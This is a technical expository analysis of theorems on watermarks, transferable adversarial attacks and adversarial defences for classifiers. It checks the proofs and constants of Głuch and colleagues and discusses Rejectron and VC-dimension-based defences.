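Suppose the value is at least 19/24, and let B* be the circuit that plays Bob's short mixture. B* is not yet a defence, because it answers after seeing the batch and a defence has to publish a model beforehand. Głuch and colleagues therefore use B* to check the published model's answers.

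1. Bob runs the learner and obtains a model f, which has error at most ε with probability at least 47/48.
2. He publishes f, and Alice replies with a batch x.
3. He runs B* on f and x, which gives labels y and a flag b.
4. He flags the batch if b = 1 or if f(x) and y differ on more than 3ε of it.

The learner, B* and the comparison together have size O(S).

If we ignore the approximation error η, a payoff of at least 19/24 means that P_hostile + P_natural ≥ 38/24. Neither probability can exceed 1, so each is at least 14/24, or 28/48.

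To show completeness, consider an Alice in the game who runs the learner herself and sends a natural batch. Since P_natural is at least 28/48 and f is inaccurate with probability at most 1/48, there is a probability of at least 27/48 that B* answers well and doesn't flag, and that y and f(x) are both mostly right. Each input has only one correct label, so y and f(x) then mostly agree and Bob does not flag the batch.

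For soundness, suppose some Alice attacks the published f. She becomes a player of the game if she first runs the learner and then attacks the resulting model. This step is why the learner must be small. P_hostile is at least 28/48, so B* answers badly without flagging with probability at most 1/48 + 20/48 = 21/48. As we saw earlier, whenever f errs on more than 7ε of an unflagged batch, y errs on more than 4ε. This is one of the bad cases just counted, so f errs this much on an unflagged batch with probability at most 21/48.

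The theorem's claimed bounds are 26/48 for completeness and 22/48 for soundness, with 1/48 to spare on each. The approximation error is 2η, which is 3/48 at the published η = 1/32. When δ is close to 1/48, both guarantees therefore weaken to 24/48, which is no better than a coin toss. Taking η = 1/96 restores the published constants but makes the list nine times as long.

Completeness has a second small gap. Bob's threshold of 3ε assumes that f errs on at most ε of the natural batch, but f can easily make more mistakes than average on a particular batch. Raising the threshold to 4ε and using a batch much larger than 1/ε fixes this, because f then rarely errs on more than 2ε of the batch. The 7ε in soundness leaves enough room for the higher threshold.

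### When Alice wins: a watermark or an attack

If the value is below 19/24, Alice has a short mixture A* of total size S such that P_hostile + P_natural < 38/24 against every Bob of size s, again up to the approximation error. Each condition for a watermark follows from applying this bound to a particular Bob.

One possible Bob copies f's answers and never flags. He almost always scores on natural batches, so P_hostile must be below about 14/24. He also scores whenever f is inaccurate, so f has error at most ε with probability above 10/24. This is the correctness guarantee in the table, and it is weak because the watermarked model may miss its error target in up to 58% of runs.

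For undetectability, Bob can answer with f(x) and set b using any test. The probability that his test flags Alice's batches can then exceed the probability that it flags natural ones by at most 14/24, or 0.58. The definition of a watermark allows a difference of only s/2, which is 0.40 for s = 19/24, so this bound is too weak to prove the result with the stated constant. Gluch and colleagues gave the same 0.58 figure when they reread the proof in 2026.

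The argument for unremovability has a more serious gap. Suppose a small copier answers Alice's batch well with probability above 19/24. The published proof adds a flag fixed at 0 and concludes that this Bob's payoff exceeds 19/24. But half of the payoff depends on how he answers natural batches, which the assumption doesn't cover.

The proof can go wrong if Alice plants too many errors. Suppose f is accurate in general but wrong on every input in her batch, and no small circuit can tell the batch from a natural one. She then holds the payoff to about ½, the lowest possible, so she may well be the A* that the proof picks. But a copier can remove the watermark by answering the opposite of f on every input, which makes all his answers on her batch correct. He would get almost everything wrong on natural batches, so his payoff in the game is also only about ½.

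A change to the payoff repairs the proof. On natural batches, Bob should score whenever he leaves the flag down, however he answers:

P_natural = Pr[err(f) > ε, or b = 0].

A copier who never flags now has P_natural = 1, so he answers Alice's batch well with probability at most 14/24, a better bound than the theorem's 19/24. The arguments for correctness and undetectability still hold. The defence also still works, because Alice may send natural batches as her own in the game, so B* must still answer them well. Both events then hold together with probability at least 14/24, and completeness is still 27/48. The 2026 follow-up uses a payoff of this kind, which rewards correct labels only on Alice's inputs.

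Uniqueness determines which of the remaining two schemes applies. If some circuit of size S answers A*'s batch with error at most 2ε at least 21/24 of the time, A* is a watermark. This watermark is poor evidence of theft because, with the theorem's constants, someone who trained independently passes the test at least 87.5% of the time, while a copier may pass up to 79% of the time. The repaired payoff lowers the copier's upper bound to 58%.

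If no circuit of size S does this well, then each errs on more than a 2ε fraction of the batch with probability above 3/24. Alice can then discard f and send only the batch, which gives a transferable attack because losing access to f doesn't help Bob.

This last step proves less than the theorem states. Transferability holds against every Bob of size S, but undetectability comes from the game, which includes only Bobs of size s. The proof does not exclude the possibility that a Bob with more than s but fewer than S gates recognises the batch. The argument therefore supports an attack against defenders of size o(√S/log S), but not against defenders as large as the attacker. A watermark's batch is already hard for every Bob within that smaller size limit, and this observation leads to the two-way theorem of 2026.

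The constants allow another degenerate case. In the earlier task, natural inputs start with 0, and inputs starting with 1 have random labels. Suppose Alice sends a natural batch with probability 7/8 and a batch of inputs starting with 1 with probability 1/8. Every Bob then has error far above 2ε with probability about 1/8 = 3/24. His flag rate differs from his rate on natural batches by at most 1/8, within the allowed 0.40. If 1/8 is slightly too small because Bob occasionally guesses well, Alice can send hostile batches a little more often. She therefore meets the theorem's constants for a transferable attack, although Bob can recognise every hostile batch from the first bit of its inputs.

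The definition's requirement that s < c would exclude this trick, but the theorem's constants for the attack don't satisfy it. A task can therefore fall under the third case without having an attack in the intended sense. Excluding such cases requires much smaller bounds on detection, which are one of the improvements in the two-way theorem.

### How often the result holds

The proof treats each input length n separately. For every sufficiently large n, it gives circuits for at least one of the three schemes, but the scheme may change with n. The theorem nevertheless claims that a single scheme works at a share of input lengths whose lim inf is at least ⅓.

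This doesn't follow automatically from having one scheme at every length, although Głuch and colleagues write that it does. The schemes can alternate. Suppose a task admits only a watermark at lengths 1 to 9, only a defence from 10 to 99, only an attack from 100 to 999, only a watermark again from 1,000 to 9,999, and so on. At n = 999, the watermark has worked at 9 of the 999 lengths, or 0.9%. Its share rises to 90% at n = 9,999 and is back to 0.9% at n = 999,999. The other two schemes go through the same cycle, so all three shares have a lim inf below 1%.

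Such a task is easy to write down if the ingredients exist, since a learning task is a sequence of distributions and we can splice different tasks together. If each ingredient admitted exactly one scheme, the spliced task would refute the theorem as stated. That condition is hard to establish with constants this weak. So the lim inf version is neither proved nor known to be false.

The conclusion does hold with the lim sup used in the 2026 follow-up, for the reason given earlier. The guarantee for any single scheme is still modest, because the scheme may be absent over very long stretches of lengths. For a particular n, the statement for each length is more informative, and it needs no notion of frequency.

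### Does a defender need T² computation?

Głuch and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from the theorem. If an attacker has computation T and a defence exists under their assumptions, T² computation is enough for the defender, up to constant factors. If a procedure with T² computation fails, they take this as evidence that the task admits a transferable attack, which rules out a watermark.

The proof gives an exponent of 2, but the other factors are substantial. To allow attackers of size T, S has to be of order T² log² T. For T = 1,000 and the η = 1/96 that the published constants require, Bob's list contains about 69 million circuits with 69 billion gates in total, while T² is one million. T also has to be at least the number of gates needed for learning. If training an accurate model takes 10^9 gates, the construction needs more than 10^18, even when the attacker uses far fewer than 10^9.

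"Whenever a defence exists" also goes beyond the theorem. The theorem guarantees a defence of size about T² when the task admits neither of the other two schemes. It does not show that every defence can be reduced to this size. Some task might have a defence of size T³ but none of size T². The theorem would then give a watermark or an attack at the smaller size, and would imply nothing about the defence of size T³.

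The inference from failure is weaker still. A defence of size T² is ruled out only if every circuit of that size fails, and the failure of one training method shows very little about the rest. Even if they all fail, the theorem guarantees only that at least one of a watermark and a transferable attack exists. In both cases Alice has the large budget, about T², and her batch is proved undetectable only to Bobs of size about T. A defender therefore can't learn from the theorem whether an attacker with budget T has a transferable attack. A task can also have more than one scheme, so an attack does not rule out a watermark. The attack consists of one batch that nobody answers well, and Alice might use a different batch for a watermark.

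A defence with the theorem's constants would also be of little practical use. Bob may flag up to 46% of natural batches and miss up to 46% of successful attacks. Repeating the check with fresh randomness and taking a vote may not help, because the probabilities are also taken over the draw of the task's pair and the training of f, so Bob might fail every time on 46% of the pairs.

The larger obstacle is that the proof gives no practical way to find the circuits. The min-max theorem guarantees that an optimal mixture exists, and Lipton and Young show that a random draw from it contains a good short list, but drawing from the mixture requires knowing it. Their paper also bounds the difficulty of finding near-optimal strategies directly. One can guess a value and a short list for each player, then check each list against every strategy of the opponent. If payoffs are easy to look up, this puts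 the problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP. Young later gave simple greedy algorithms that find such lists, but they need the payoff matrix, which for s = 1,000 may have 10^6477 rows. Each entry is a probability over the random pair, the samples and both parties' coin flips.

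## Is the watermark needed as a third option?

Gluch and colleagues proved in 2026 that every learnable classification task admits a transferable attack or an adversarial defence when the fixed party has roughly the square of its opponents' circuit size. With this size gap, an existence theorem therefore doesn't need the watermark as a third case. The hidden batch of a watermark fools every defender of the copier's size, which makes it a transferable attack.

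### From an attack on each model to one attack on all

Gluch and colleagues start by asking whether, if each model in a class can be fooled by some attack, there is a single transferable attack that fools them all, and when this follows.

An older, stronger conjecture is that if two models have low error on a task but are both vulnerable to adversarial examples, then examples made for one also fool the other. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) considered it in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* and found that a version of it holds for linear and quadratic models that tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Their attack shifted every image slightly away from the average of its own digit and towards the average of the other. This reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a quadratic model's from 99.3% to 51%. Their analysis implies that any accurate pair of linear and quadratic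 models for this task is vulnerable to the same shift.

They then produced a counterexample by giving two central pixels opposite signs in every image of a 3 and equal signs in every image of a 7. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels to identify the digit, but a linear model cannot use this clue. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, small perturbations still fooled each model, but those that fooled one did not fool the other.

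An attacker can still fool both models by applying both perturbations at once. So the counterexample shows that an attack on one model may not transfer to another, but it doesn't rule out a single attack that fools both. Combining attacks is easy for two models, but an attacker who faces every circuit up to a given size has to fool a huge number of them. Whether she can do so depends on how much larger than theirs her own circuit is allowed to be.

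### The two-way theorem

The theorem is Lemma 18 in the 2026 paper. Let t = √S/(4 log S), and suppose that a learner of size t reaches error below ε with confidence 1 − δ. The model it outputs must be a deterministic classifier with a description of at most 3t bits, and one labelled example must fit into 4t gates. Alice sends a single input instead of a batch. Choose constants c, s, α and κ between 0 and 1 such that

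κ((2 − α)(1 − c) − sα) > 1 + ε + δ.

Then at least one of two schemes exists, with frequency ½ in the lim sup sense explained earlier.

- A transferable attack of size O(S). Every defender of size 4t answers Alice's input wrongly with probability at least c, and his flag rate on it differs from his natural flag rate by less than s.
- An adversarial defence of size O(S + S_E), where S_E is the number of gates needed to run the published model. For every attacker of size 3t, either the model errs with probability below s_AD, or the flag rates differ by at least c_AD on average over Bob's training.

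The defence's two bounds are

s_AD = ε + δ + 2 − κ((2 − α)(1 − c) − sα) and c_AD = sακ/2.

The condition on the constants is equivalent to s_AD < 1, and without it the defence would guarantee nothing. When α is close to 0 and κ is close to 1, s_AD is close to 2c + ε + δ. The theorem therefore gives, at best, either an attack with error c or a defence with error a little above 2c.

This answers the question about transfer, but for attackers and defenders of different sizes. If every defender of size O(S + S_E) loses to some attacker of size 3t, then a single attacker of size O(S) beats every defender of size 4t. Gluch and colleagues call the result good news either way, because if no defence exists, nobody with the stated resources could have built one. But the attack only rules out defenders of size about √S, so a defender with about S gates, as many as the attacker, might still succeed.

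### A payoff for correct answers and detection

The proof again puts all small circuits into one zero-sum game, but Alice no longer supplies a model. She sends an input x, and Bob returns a label y and a flag. Let G be his flag rate on Alice's inputs minus his flag rate on natural ones. Apart from a factor slightly above 1, which absorbs approximation error, Bob's payoff is

Pr[y = h(x)]/(1 − c) + G/s.

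Bob's strategy also includes a choice between G and −G, so he can score by flagging hostile inputs less often than natural ones.

If the value of the game is below 1, then by Lipton and Young's theorem Alice has a short list of circuits that keeps the payoff below 1 against every Bob of size 4t. With the better choice of sign, neither term of the payoff is negative, so each must be below 1. Bob is therefore right with probability below 1 − c, and his flag rates differ by less than s. These are the two conditions for a transferable attack, and both hold against the same Bobs. In its attack case, the three-way proof showed undetectability only against much smaller Bobs.

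The bound on detection is slightly better than the theorem states. Bob can always guess the label with a fair coin, which for c = 0.10 gives him 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 from the first term. The second term must then be less than 0.44, so no test that leaves a gate free for the coin reaches a gap of 0.44s.

If the value is at least 1, then after removing the extra factor, Bob has a circuit B* of size O(S) with payoff at least κ against every Alice of size 4t. B* answers only after seeing x, so Bob still has to turn it into a defence with a published model.

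### The private coin

Bob builds the defence in four steps.

1. He runs the learner and obtains a model f.
2. He draws the samples and random bits that B* needs, flips a fair coin, and keeps all of these secret.
3. He publishes f and a general description of his flagging rule.
4. If the coin came up heads, he flags x when B* flags it (or when B* does not, if the chosen sign is negative). If it came up tails, he flags x when the label from B* differs from f(x).

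He flips the coin once, during training. If he flipped it again for every input, a rise in one check's flag rate could cancel a fall in the other's. The definition takes the absolute difference in flag rates for each outcome of training and then averages these, so with a fixed coin each check contributes half of its own absolute difference.

To see why this works, consider natural inputs first. An Alice who sends natural inputs has G = 0, so B* must answer them correctly with probability at least κ(1 − c). The model f errs on them with probability at most ε + δ. Two correct labels are always equal, so f and B* disagree on a natural input with probability at most

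1 − κ(1 − c) + ε + δ.

Any Alice of size 3t who attacks f has total size 4t if she first runs the learner herself, so B* has payoff at least κ against her. Detection contributes at least ακ to this payoff, or correct answers contribute more than (1 − α)κ. In the first case, the heads check alone gives the required average difference of sακ/2. In the second case, B* errs on her inputs with probability at most 1 − (1 − α)(1 − c)κ.

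Whenever f is wrong on one of her inputs, B* either gives the same wrong label or disagrees with f. So if f is wrong much more often than B*, the disagreement check must flag her inputs more often than natural ones. If the flag rates differ by less than sακ/2 overall, the disagreement rate on her inputs exceeds the natural rate by less than sακ. The sum of sακ, the natural disagreement rate and the error of B* is exactly s_AD.

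### Why each input needs one correct label

The bound on natural disagreement fails when an input can have several correct answers. Suppose the task is to name any whole number greater than x. If f answers x + 1 and B* answers x + 2, both are always right and they always disagree. The tails check then flags every natural input, so it cannot flag hostile inputs any more often, even if f gets every hostile input wrong.

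Bob can't fix this by checking whether f(x) is valid, because he only sees examples of valid answers and may have no way to test a new one. This step works for any number of possible labels, as long as each input has only one correct label. The proof therefore does not extend to generative tasks, and Gluch and colleagues built a generative task with neither an attack nor a defence below a quadratic gap.

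### How a watermark becomes an attack

Alice can turn a watermark into a transferable attack by computing her model and hidden batch as before, but sending only the batch. Unremovability covers every copier within the size limit, including one who ignores the model, so defenders within that limit also answer the batch badly. Undetectability holds against copiers who can examine the model, so it also holds against defenders who never receive it.

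Converting a watermark into a transferable attack doesn't use the watermark's correctness or uniqueness. A watermark is thus a transferable attack that also guarantees that the accompanying model is accurate and that some larger circuit can answer the batch well. An owner needs both guarantees, but the two-way theorem provides neither. The theorem also doesn't determine whether a particular task admits a watermark. Since the converted attack only fools defenders of the copier's size, a task can have both a watermark and a defence that uses a larger circuit.

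The three-way theorem of Głuch and colleagues already implied a choice between attack and defence, and they work out its constants for a single input. The published unremovability bound limits a copier's probability of answering well to at most 19/24, so the attack causes an error with probability at least 5/24, about 0.21. The flag rates may differ by up to 0.58. For the defence, the probabilities of a missed attack and a false alarm add up to 0.92, so the model may be wrong on 92% of an attacker's inputs.

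With the repaired payoff from the previous section, the attack's guaranteed error rises from 0.21 to 0.42.

The conversion guarantees much less for large batches, because the older definition only requires errors on more than a fraction 2ε of the batch. At ε = 0.01, an attack that causes this many errors with probability 0.21 is only guaranteed an expected error of about 0.004, which is less than the error the model may have on natural inputs.

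### How much the constants improve

Moving the 19/24 threshold in the three-way proof strengthens either the attack or the defence and weakens the other. With the threshold at 1 − c, the proof gives either an attack with error c and a flag-rate gap of up to 1 − 2c, or a defence with error up to 4c + 4δ. A small c makes the attack easy to detect, while a c close to ¼ makes the defence's error bound too weak to be useful. Gluch and colleagues compare the two proofs at two values of c.

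| Proof | Attack: error at least | Attack: flag-rate gap below | Defence: error below | Defence: or flag-rate gap at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way, c ≈ 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.0005 |
| Two-way, c ≈ 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.001 |
| Three-way, c = 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.000005 |
| Two-way, c = 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00005 |

The biggest improvement is in how hard the attack is to detect. The earlier trick mixes natural inputs with randomly labelled ones that anyone can recognise from their first bit. At c ≈ 0.21, the three-way proof's bounds still allow this trick if Alice sends the recognisable inputs 43% of the time. Under the two-way theorem, she would have to send them less than 2% of the time, which would add less than one percentage point to Bob's error.

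The older defence can have a much larger flag-rate gap than the last column shows, as long as the bound on its error rises by the same amount. At c = 0.10, for example, the older proof also gives a defence with error below 0.54 or a gap of at least 0.10. The two-way theorem gives the same error bound at c ≈ 0.21, but with a gap of only 0.001. So the newer proof gets a well-hidden attack partly because it requires a much weaker form of detection from the defence.

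### What the theorem gives at 1% error

Corollary 19 simplifies the theorem by setting c = 10ε, s = δ = ε, κ = 1 − ε and α = ε/κ, for any ε below 1/25. The attack then has error at least 10ε and a flag-rate gap below ε. The defence has error below 25ε or a gap of at least ε²/2.

At ε = 0.01, at least one of the following exists.

- An attack on which every small defender errs with probability at least 0.10, while his flag rates on hostile and natural inputs differ by less than 0.01.
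- A defence such that, for every small attacker, the published model errs with probability below about 0.25, or the flag rates differ by at least 0.00005.

The 0.25 consists of up to 0.129 for natural disagreement between f and B*, up to 0.118 for B*'s errors on hostile inputs, and 0.0001 for excess disagreement that the rule may miss.

The attack raises a defender's error from 1% to at least 10%, so the defender may still answer up to 90% of hostile inputs correctly. This is a weaker result than the phrase "fools every defender" suggests. A task may also admit both the attack and the defence, because the attack guarantees an error of only 10% and the defence tolerates 25%.

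A flag-rate gap of 0.00005 is one extra flag per 20,000 inputs, so Bob can learn almost nothing from it about a single input. Suppose he knows his natural flag rate exactly and wants to recognise a hostile source 95% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. If he flags half of all natural inputs, he needs about a billion inputs from the same source. If he flags 1% of them, he still needs about 43 million.

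Even these numbers hold only if every trained rule has the average gap. The definition also allows one training run in 20,000 to produce a perfect detector and all the others to produce useless ones, and more inputs would not help Bob if his rule were useless. So a defence that meets its definition only through this gap does not protect Bob in practice.

Other constants give the defence a more useful guaranteed gap. With c = s = 0.10, α = 0.5 and κ = 0.99, the gap is about 0.025, which Bob can detect with around 4,400 inputs even if he flags half of natural inputs. But the defence's error bound rises to 0.73, and the attack's flag-rate gap may now be as large as 0.10. Because c_AD = sακ/2, the defence's guaranteed gap is always less than half the largest gap the attack may have.

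The better constants also require much larger circuits. At ε = 0.01, the general bound for a short list requires about 8·10^8 · ln N circuits, where N is the number of opposing strategies. Against opponents with 1,000 gates, that is about 12 trillion circuits with 12 quadrillion gates in total, while the three-way proof uses 7.6 million circuits. The theorem's O(S) hides this factor, which grows roughly as 1/(s²(1 − κ)²).

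### Is the quadratic gap necessary?

Let the fixed party have size S and its opponents size S^(1/ρ). For classification tasks, the two-way theorem covers every ρ above 2, provided a small enough circuit can learn the task. Nobody knows whether this quadratic gap is needed, and Gluch and colleagues ask whether some classification task has neither an attack nor a defence when the gap is smaller.

A counterexample for ρ below 2 would need, for every Alice of size S, a Bob of size S^(1/ρ) who answers her inputs well or detects them, and for every Bob of size S, an Alice of size S^(1/ρ) who beats him.

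The earlier example of a task with 1,000 weak spots shows why a counterexample is hard to construct. In that task, a tenfold advantage in storage, far less than a quadratic one, was enough to give Alice an attack or Bob a defence. A real counterexample would need a task where Alice can't combine her attacks with so little extra storage.

The counterexample for generative tasks doesn't apply to classification either. It relies on an active defence, in which Bob does more computation after the input arrives, succeeding where every published model fails. In a classification task, Bob could do this extra computation inside his flagging rule and compare the result with f(x), using the same private coin as above. This turns any active defence into an ordinary one about as large as training and inference combined.

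To prove that a smaller gap is enough, one would have to shrink the fixed party's list of circuits. One could try to make these circuits share most of their gates, or to show that classification needs far fewer of them.

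## Does bounded VC dimension guarantee an adversarial defence?

Bounded VC dimension guarantees a defence against attackers of any size, but a defender of realistic size can run it only if he has an efficient empirical risk minimiser (ERM) for the class. Bob needs no quadratic advantage over Alice here, and the proof gives him an explicit algorithm instead of an unknown mixture of circuits. Głuch and colleagues built this defence on Rejectron, an algorithm that Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Perturbations*.

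### The lemma and its missing condition

Suppose every ground truth a task can produce belongs to a class H_n whose VC dimension d is at most polynomial in the input length n. Then, for every sufficiently small ε, Bob has a defence with these properties, by the lemma of Głuch and colleagues.

- Bob's circuit has size poly(n/ε), and Alice's may have any size.
- The batch has poly(n)/ε³ inputs.
- Correctness and completeness each hold with probability at least 1 − ε.
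- Soundness fails with probability at most ε.

The defence works at every input length, so the lemma needs no notion of frequency. Bob's circuit depends only on H_n, so a single circuit protects every task whose ground truths are in H_n.

The lemma's statement omits an assumption used in the last sentence of its proof, that a circuit of size polynomial in d can implement an ERM. The circuit's size must also be allowed to grow with n and the number of examples, since the ERM has to read the examples. Some condition of this kind is necessary. A family of pseudorandom functions with n-bit keys has VC dimension at most n, but if the family is secure, no polynomial-size circuit can learn a random member to low error. So if secure pseudorandom functions exist, a polynomial-size Bob fails at correctness before Alice acts, and the lemma is false as printed.

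A class with polynomially bounded VC dimension has a polynomial-size defence against all attackers if it also has a polynomial-size ERM.

### How Rejectron works

A model cannot answer arbitrary test inputs correctly one at a time, for two reasons. Some inputs may lie far from all the training data, so nothing determines their labels. An attacker can also find one input on which the model errs and send it repeatedly. Rejectron handles the first problem by abstaining and the second by examining all the test inputs together before deciding which to answer.

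It starts with m labelled training examples and receives a batch of m unlabelled inputs.

1. Use the ERM to find a function h in the class that fits all the training examples.
2. Look for a function c in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining batch inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on at most a fraction ε of the batch, stop. Otherwise reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

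The ground truth fits the training data, so it is always one of the candidates for c. Therefore, for every batch, the algorithm can't stop while h is wrong on unrejected inputs that make up more than an ε fraction of the batch. Each round before the last rejects more than an ε fraction of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε such rounds.

Bob can solve step 2 with an ERM. He makes a data set with m + 1 copies of each training example, labelled by h, and one copy of each remaining batch input, labelled with the opposite of h's answer. Getting one training example wrong adds m + 1 errors, more than getting the entire batch wrong, so the ERM keeps all the training labels and then gets as many of the opposite labels right as it can. Usually no function in the class fits this data set perfectly, so Bob needs an ERM that minimises errors on arbitrarily labelled data, which can be much harder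 than fitting noise-free examples.

Intervals on a line show why several rounds may be necessary. Suppose Bob has 1,000 training examples, all labelled 0, and h labels everything 0. The true interval may still contain some of the batch inputs, but it must lie in a gap between neighbouring training examples. Let ε = 0.05, so 50 of the 1,000 batch inputs may remain in doubt. Suppose one gap contains 300 of these inputs, another contains 120, and no other gap contains more than 20. Rejectron rejects the 300 inputs in the first round and the 120 in the second, then stops. The true interval lies in a single gap, so at most 20 of the remaining 580 answers are wrong.

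A natural batch would almost never cause a rejection here. The chance that a particular gap receives at least 51 of 1,000 natural inputs is at most 2^(−51), so the chance that any of the 1,001 gaps does is less than one in a trillion.

### Error and rejection bounds

To measure unnecessary rejections, Goldwasser and colleagues consider a natural batch. The attacker may replace some or all of it after seeing the training data, the model, the ground truth and the algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following two bounds hold whatever batch the attacker chooses.

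- The wrong answers that Rejectron doesn't reject make up at most ε* of the batch.
- Its final rule rejects at most ε* of the original natural batch.

With VC dimension d and m examples,

ε* = √((2d/m) log2(2m)) + (1/m) log2(1/δ).

Bob doesn't need any secrets. Rejectron is deterministic, so the attacker can work out in advance exactly what it will reject, but the bounds still hold. She can force many rejections, but apart from an ε* fraction, these all fall on inputs she changed.

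For d = 10 and ε* = δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 4.63 million training examples and a batch of the same size, compared with the bound of about 29,500 examples for ordinary learning at this accuracy. The error falls as √(d/m) instead of d/m because the attacker can cause many rounds of rejection. Functions that agree on the training data disagree on natural inputs with probability of order d/m, up to logarithms, so each round may reject that fraction of natural inputs. Over 1/ε rounds, the total is d/(εm), which equals the permitted error ε when ε = √(d/m). In the interval example, each gap contains only about 0.1% of natural inputs, but an attacker can make Rejectron reject the inputs in nearly 20 gaps.

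Up to logarithmic factors, no learner can do better on every class. The lower bound uses functions that label exactly d whole numbers 1 and all others 0. Training inputs are uniform over the numbers from 1 to 8m, while test inputs and the d numbers labelled 1 all lie among the first k = √(8dm). With d = 10 and m = 10,000, training inputs range up to 80,000 and test inputs up to 894. The learner will usually have seen fewer than half of those 894 numbers and fewer than half of the ten labelled 1. If it rejects the unseen numbers, it rejects at least 0.56% of natural inputs. If it labels them 0, it is wrong on at least 0.56% of test inputs, and labelling them 1 is much worse. Because the test distribution is fixed, even unlimited unlabelled test inputs would not help.

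Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some classes, keeping errors and rejections of natural inputs below ε in total requires both the training set and the batch to contain on the order of d/ε² inputs. In the proof of the second lower bound, the attacker picks some unseen natural inputs labelled 0 and some unseen inputs labelled 1, then repeats each equally often. The learner can't tell which repeated inputs have which label, so it must either reject them all or accept some errors.

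Noise makes the guarantees much weaker. Suppose the best function in the class disagrees with up to 1% of the labels on both natural and hostile inputs. For some classes, the error rate and the rate of rejections of natural inputs then add up to at least 3.5% on average, however much data there is. Rejectron's guaranteed upper bounds approach 30% for errors and 57% for natural rejections as the data grow, and the learner has to know the noise rate in advance.

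### From rejecting inputs to flagging a batch

Rejectron isn't a defence as Głuch and colleagues define it, because it never publishes a model for Alice to study and it rejects individual inputs instead of flagging the batch. But its first step doesn't use the batch, so Bob can carry out that step before he receives the batch.

1. Bob draws N = d log²(d)/ε³ labelled examples, finds a function f in the class that fits them, and publishes f.
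2. Alice sends a batch of N inputs.
3. Bob continues Rejectron from its second step, with f as h and the same training examples. He sets its error parameter to ε*, which is at most ε/2 for this N when ε is small enough.
4. He flags the batch if Rejectron rejects more than ⅔ε of it.

Correctness follows from the PAC bound, which gives f an error of at most ε/2 with probability at least 1 − ε. Completeness holds because, with the same probability, Rejectron rejects at most ε/2 of a natural batch that Alice has left unchanged, and the flagging threshold is ⅔ε. For soundness, if Bob doesn't flag a batch, at most ⅔ε of its inputs were rejected and f errs on at most ε/2 among the rest, so the total error is at most 7ε/6, well within the 7ε that the definition allows. Soundness never fails, because Rejectron's bound on errors holds for every batch.

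(The formula for N breaks down at d = 1, where log 1 = 0 and Bob gets no examples. Replacing log²(d) with log²(2d) solves this.)

At d = 10 and ε = 0.01, with base-2 logarithms, N is about 110 million, and Rejectron may need up to 446 rounds of rejection. Copying every training example N + 1 times would produce more than 10^16 rows per round, but an ERM that accepts weighted examples avoids the copying.

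If Bob only has to flag the batch, Rejectron's first search is enough. He flags it if the search finds a function that fits his training data but disagrees with f on more than ε of the batch. The ground truth fits his data, so f is wrong on at most ε of any batch he leaves unflagged, whatever Alice does.

To bound false alarms, draw 2m natural inputs and split them at random into m for training and m for the batch. If two functions disagree on k of the 2m inputs, all k land in the batch with probability at most 2^(−k). A class of VC dimension d produces at most about (2m)^d different labellings of 2m inputs, hence at most (2m)^(2d) pairs. So the probability that some pair agrees on the training half but disagrees on more than ε of the batch is at most (2m)^(2d) · 2^(−εm). This is below δ once

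m ≥ (2d log2(2m) + log2(1/δ))/ε.

For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, Bob needs about 32,700 training examples and an equally large batch, instead of 110 million of each. That many examples are also enough for f itself to have error at most 1%. He calls the ERM only twice. The published lemma's factor of 1/ε³ therefore comes from a method, Rejectron, that does more than a defence requires. Its later rounds help Bob answer the harmless part of a partly hostile batch.

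### Why single inputs are not enough

The lower bound of order d/ε² applies to learners that reject individual inputs, so it doesn't limit the simpler test. Even so, some tasks of small VC dimension have no defence for small batches. Let D be uniform over all n-bit inputs, and let the ground truth be 1 on d randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the rest. This class has VC dimension d, and an ERM for it is easy to write because it only has to count the labels of each input. A Bob of polynomial size will almost certainly never see an input labelled 1, while an Alice of unlimited size can find all d of them.

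Alice puts slightly more than 7εq of these inputs into a batch of q and fills the rest with natural inputs. Since f has low error and Bob knows nothing about where the ones are, f gets almost all of the inputs she chose wrong. To Bob, the batch looks like q random inputs, so he flags it no more often than a natural batch. This works as long as 7εq is below d. A polynomial-size defence for this task therefore needs batches of at least about d/(7ε) inputs, or 143 for d = 10 and ε = 0.01. For larger batches, Alice would have to repeat inputs, and Bob can spot the repetition. The simple test needs a batch of order d/ε up to logarithms, so its dependence on d and ε is close to the best possible.

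This limits what the lemma implies about transferable attacks. Głuch and colleagues conclude that bounded VC dimension rules them out. For batches of the defence's size, their conclusion holds when the attack's probabilities satisfy c′ − s′/2 > 2ε, by the earlier argument that an attack excludes a defence. The mismatch between the thresholds of 2ε and 7ε doesn't matter here because the defence achieves 7ε/6. The conclusion also requires the attack to be strong enough to fool a Bob who can run the defence, including its ERM.

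However, the task above does have a transferable attack when each batch is a single input. Half of the time Alice sends an input labelled 1, and otherwise she sends a natural input. No Bob of polynomial size can tell the two apart, so every such Bob is wrong about half of the time. Alice needs roughly as many samples as there are inputs, which makes the attack infeasible for large n, but the lemma is stated for attackers of any size.

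Goldwasser and colleagues also showed the benefit of examining test inputs together in a small experiment. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. For each letter, an attacker took one misclassified image and made 3,000 copies, slightly changing a single pixel in each. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns to abstain but doesn't use the test set, misclassified every copy. A simple detector trained to distinguish training images from test images had low error and rejected few natural images. SelectiveNet did well on a second test set that contained capital letters, with an error of 0.81%. The attacker did not try to evade the detector, so the experiment gives little evidence of how it would perform against one who did. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had bypassed all ten detection methods they examined. Rejectron's proof covers attackers who know the method,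 but the detector in the experiment is a simplified version without that guarantee.

### What Bob has to compute

Rejectron sometimes needs more than an ordinary efficient learner, but the problem may not require a full ERM. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, found the exact requirement for learners that reject individual inputs. They study PQ learning, Goldwasser and colleagues' version of the problem, in which training inputs come from a distribution P and test inputs from an arbitrary distribution Q. The learner must have low error on Q and reject few inputs from P.

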